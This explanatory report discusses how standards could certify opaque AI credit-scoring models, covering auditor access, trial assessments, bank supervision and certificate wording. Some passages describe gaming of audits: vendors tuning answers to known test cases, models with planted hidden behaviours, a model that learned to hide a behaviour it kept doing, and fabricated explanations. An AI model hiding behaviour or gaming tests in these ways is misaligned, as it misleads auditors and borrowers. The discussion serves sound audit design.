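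The same study found that excluding disputed questions raises reported accuracy without changing any answer. If a tool answers 860 of 1,000 questions correctly, but only 50 of the 100 that human reviewers disagree about, dropping those 100 raises its accuracy from 86% to 90%. A clause that sets a minimum accuracy should therefore specify which cases count.

### How much access does an assessor need?

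Most of the draft clauses require only *black-box access*, which lets an assessor send inputs to a model and see the outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this level of access, because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system and works for any type of model. The paper adds that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice.

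That guarantee holds only if the assessor tests the system the lender actually uses. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, warn that developers who know about the tests can change a model's answers to the test cases without fixing its flaws. The assessor can make this harder by choosing cases in secret and comparing the tested model's answers with scores in the lender's log.

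Casper and colleagues also argue that black-box tests can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out without further assumptions. They want auditors to have *white-box access* to a model's weights and activations, and *outside-the-box access* to information such as training data, code and the developer's own test results. If an auditor trained classifiers on the credit tool's activations and none could detect an applicant's ethnic origin, this would be stronger evidence that the tool doesn't use ethnic origin than a batch of similar scores. The auditor might also find from the training data that few past borrowers were self-employed, and so test the tool more on self-employed applicants.

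Vendors may fear that such access would leak trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that a vendor could run the auditor's tests on its own servers, let the auditor work in a secure room on its premises, or rely on confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear facilities on site.

More recent experiments suggest that access to a model's internals helps less than one might expect. In *AuditBench* (2026), an AI agent used tools to look for behaviours that researchers had hidden in language models. The best black-box tools outperformed every tool that needed the model's activations. White-box tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for one type of model, but made almost no difference for another. On average across the tools, the agent identified the hidden behaviour 51.3% of the time in the easiest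 type of model and 22.2% of the time in the hardest. If an assessor finds no hidden behaviour with tools like these, that is only weak evidence that the model has none.

This weakens the case for requiring every vendor to hand over its model's weights. It doesn't refute Casper and colleagues, since an auditor with white-box access can also use black-box tools, and better white-box tools may be developed.

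*Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results with planted faults can also depend heavily on how researchers trained the fault into the model. The paper's own measure is more useful for a standard. It is how much better an AI agent with an interpretability tool predicts a model's behaviour than an agent without the tool. An assessor could test a vendor's explanations in the same way, by asking two groups to predict new scores and showing the explanations to only one group.

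Standards bodies could test the assessors too. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), GPT-6 Astra audited medical models that could contain planted flaws. It could run code and get predictions but could not see the models' weights. The researchers made flawed and clean models return predictions in the same form and recorded every call to catch attempts to look inside the models. A body that accredits assessors could send each one credit models with known faults and publish how many it finds.

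### What trial assessments found

Researchers have tested full assessments on a few systems. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) describes a sample certification that used a questionnaire from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The team could not reach a positive result. On reliability, the application performed well enough within its defined scope, but its documentation was incomplete and it lacked robustness testing. A vendor can fix both problems without learning how its model reaches a decision.

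*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) applied Fraunhofer's catalogue to a system that recognises emotions in faces. The assessment did not count as a conformity assessment under the AI Act, because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard and the Act prescribes its own procedures. A vendor that volunteers for such a trial may find gaps early, but it will still have to go through the official procedure.

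Other assessments rely more on what staff report. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes a pilot that used interviews and a matrix for rating an organisation's practices. One of the systems was already out of use and another was still in testing. The first set of interviews showed that questions were missing for certain roles and stages of development, so the researchers added them. Interviews can uncover a missing procedure, but the vendor's staff can't explain why the applicant scored 540 if they don't know.

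### How bank supervisors treat opaque models

Bank supervisors have had to judge complicated models for much longer than AI assessors have. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. Few of the guidelines mention explainability, but many imply it, for instance because validators are expected to judge whether a model is conceptually sound. A deep neural network may be unable to meet such rules if they are read strictly. Opacity can also raise a model's risk rating, which brings closer scrutiny. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that the guidelines therefore make explainability more important for the models that lack it.

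Supervisors disagree about models that firms buy from vendors. The UAE's central bank considers a third-party model unfit for purpose if the firm using it does not fully understand it, so the lender could not use its vendor's model there. Japan's regulator accepts that a firm may have to validate such a model with the best information available. The 2011 American guidance suggested relying more on *sensitivity analysis* (changing the inputs and watching the output) and on comparisons with other models.

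In April 2026, the US Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced that guidance. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) accepts that interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical than evaluating a model's theory. It also recommends comparing predictions with real outcomes and having the model challenged by independent experts with enough authority to get it changed. For bought models, sound practice still includes understanding the design and the development data, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

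Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring this guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance excludes generative AI and agents, so it would not cover the language-model tool. One of the agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

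The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for the agency's examiners, published in November, which sets no requirements for banks. "Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI. The framework covers credit decisions and bases controls on what could go wrong and how much the system does on its own, not on how sophisticated the system is. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents (OCC, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists explainability as one of many factors in classifying a use, including reversibility and the effect on customers.

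Comparing predictions with outcomes does little for anyone who is refused a loan, because a bank can make that comparison only for the loans it made. A standard that copied this approach from bank supervision would therefore need extra tests on refused applications.

Someone would also need to set the limits. CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels. If other standards do the same, the vendor could choose figures such as the 95% in the table, and a lender that wants stricter ones would have to negotiate for them.

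### Should a standard allow opaque models at all?

Cynthia Rudin would allow opaque models in decisions like this one only if nobody can build an interpretable model that is about as accurate. This would make an assessor's job much easier, because an assessor checking a points table needs no special access to the model and doesn't have to wonder whether the vendor trained its explanations to pass the test.

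A committee that adopted her rule would have to define "interpretable". A decision tree with 800 branches is readable in principle, but nobody could hold it in mind. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite work suggesting that people can understand only about seven rules or nodes. Any limit, including the 15 inputs in the draft clause, is somewhat arbitrary. A flat ban on opaque models could also hurt borrowers if a better opaque model would have approved more people who can repay.

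Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing in a personal capacity and not for the bank that published them, would accept some opacity if a model performs well. They suggest requiring developers to justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones. A supervisor could then waive part of the explainability standard if the complex model is "unambiguously and significantly better" and falls only slightly short of the standard. Firms would then need safeguards such as frequent retesting, human oversight and automatic mechanisms to stop the model in extreme situations. For models that help determine how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could restrict the types of loan covered or limit how far a model can lower the requirement.

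The best argument for this position is that wrong decisions are what hurt applicants, and tests measure wrong decisions directly. A readable model can still be bad, and in the apartment-price experiments people who could read a model were worse at catching its large mistakes. But tests miss faults that nobody looks for. An applicant in the EU may also have a right to know the principles "actually applied", and good average performance doesn't reveal them. Running the model with changed inputs can partly reveal those principles.

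"Significantly better" also needs a definition. Suppose 400 of 10,000 borrowers default when a lender uses the points table, and 380 of another 10,000 default when it uses the opaque model. The difference of 20 could easily be due to chance, so the vendor should state how uncertain its comparison is.

IEEE 7001 instead deliberately sets some levels of transparency beyond what was possible when it was written. A published target gives researchers something to aim for and buyers something to request. This matters because vendors may not fund research that no customer has asked for. Because the higher levels are optional, a vendor can honestly report that it hasn't reached them.

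Making such a target compulsory would be riskier. If a vendor must give the true reasons for a language model's score but has no way to find them, it may supply text that only looks convincing. Google's accidental training experiment showed how a model can learn to stop mentioning a behaviour while still doing it. A committee might also require today's most popular explanation tool and leave vendors stuck with it after better ones appear.

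A standard can encourage research more safely by requiring a measurement without setting a pass mark. For example, a clause could read, "The vendor shall report the share of 300 refusals in which the first stated reason passed the test in Annex C." Vendors reporting 55% and 97% would both comply, but the lender could see the difference. The committee could set a minimum in the next edition, once it knew what vendors can achieve.

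Rudin's rule seems the better default for consumer credit, provided that a vendor can overturn it with a fair comparison. The most useful inputs are probably few and easy to name, and applicants need reasons they can act on. The rule would work badly for a tool that checks photographs of payslips for forgery, because there may be no readable model that is good enough. A standard for that tool would have to rely on tests of its behaviour and on a person who examines the original document before the lender accuses anyone of fraud.

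### What should a certificate say?

Most of the draft clauses would not require anyone to understand a credit model before it is certified, but a lender that sees "certified" may assume that somebody has. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers only how the vendor manages its AI work, and even a product certificate can mislead if it doesn't specify what the assessor did. Loan officers who already follow scores too readily could take the certificate as another reason not to check them.

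Casper and colleagues conclude that people need to know an auditor's access and methods to interpret the results properly. A certificate for the credit model could therefore read:

> We tested version 3.2 of this model in May 2027 by sending it applications. We had no access to its structure or training data. It met the clauses on disclosure, record-keeping, behaviour and explanations. We did not establish how the model reaches its scores. This certificate does not cover later versions.

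The title also matters. "Tested for consistent scores and accurate refusal reasons" is a narrower claim than "Certified explainable AI", and an assessor can defend it. The results should appear as numbers, so that a lender can tell a vendor that barely passed from one that passed easily. One way to add detail is to report the main weakness and a recommended action beside the ordinary result, as *CEDAR-42001* does.

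A certificate limited to one version would be awkward for a vendor that retrains its model every night. The certificate could instead cover the vendor's procedure for testing each new version, as long as it names that procedure and the assessor regularly repeats some of the tests. The vendor would have to withdraw the certificate from any version that failed and tell the lender the same day.
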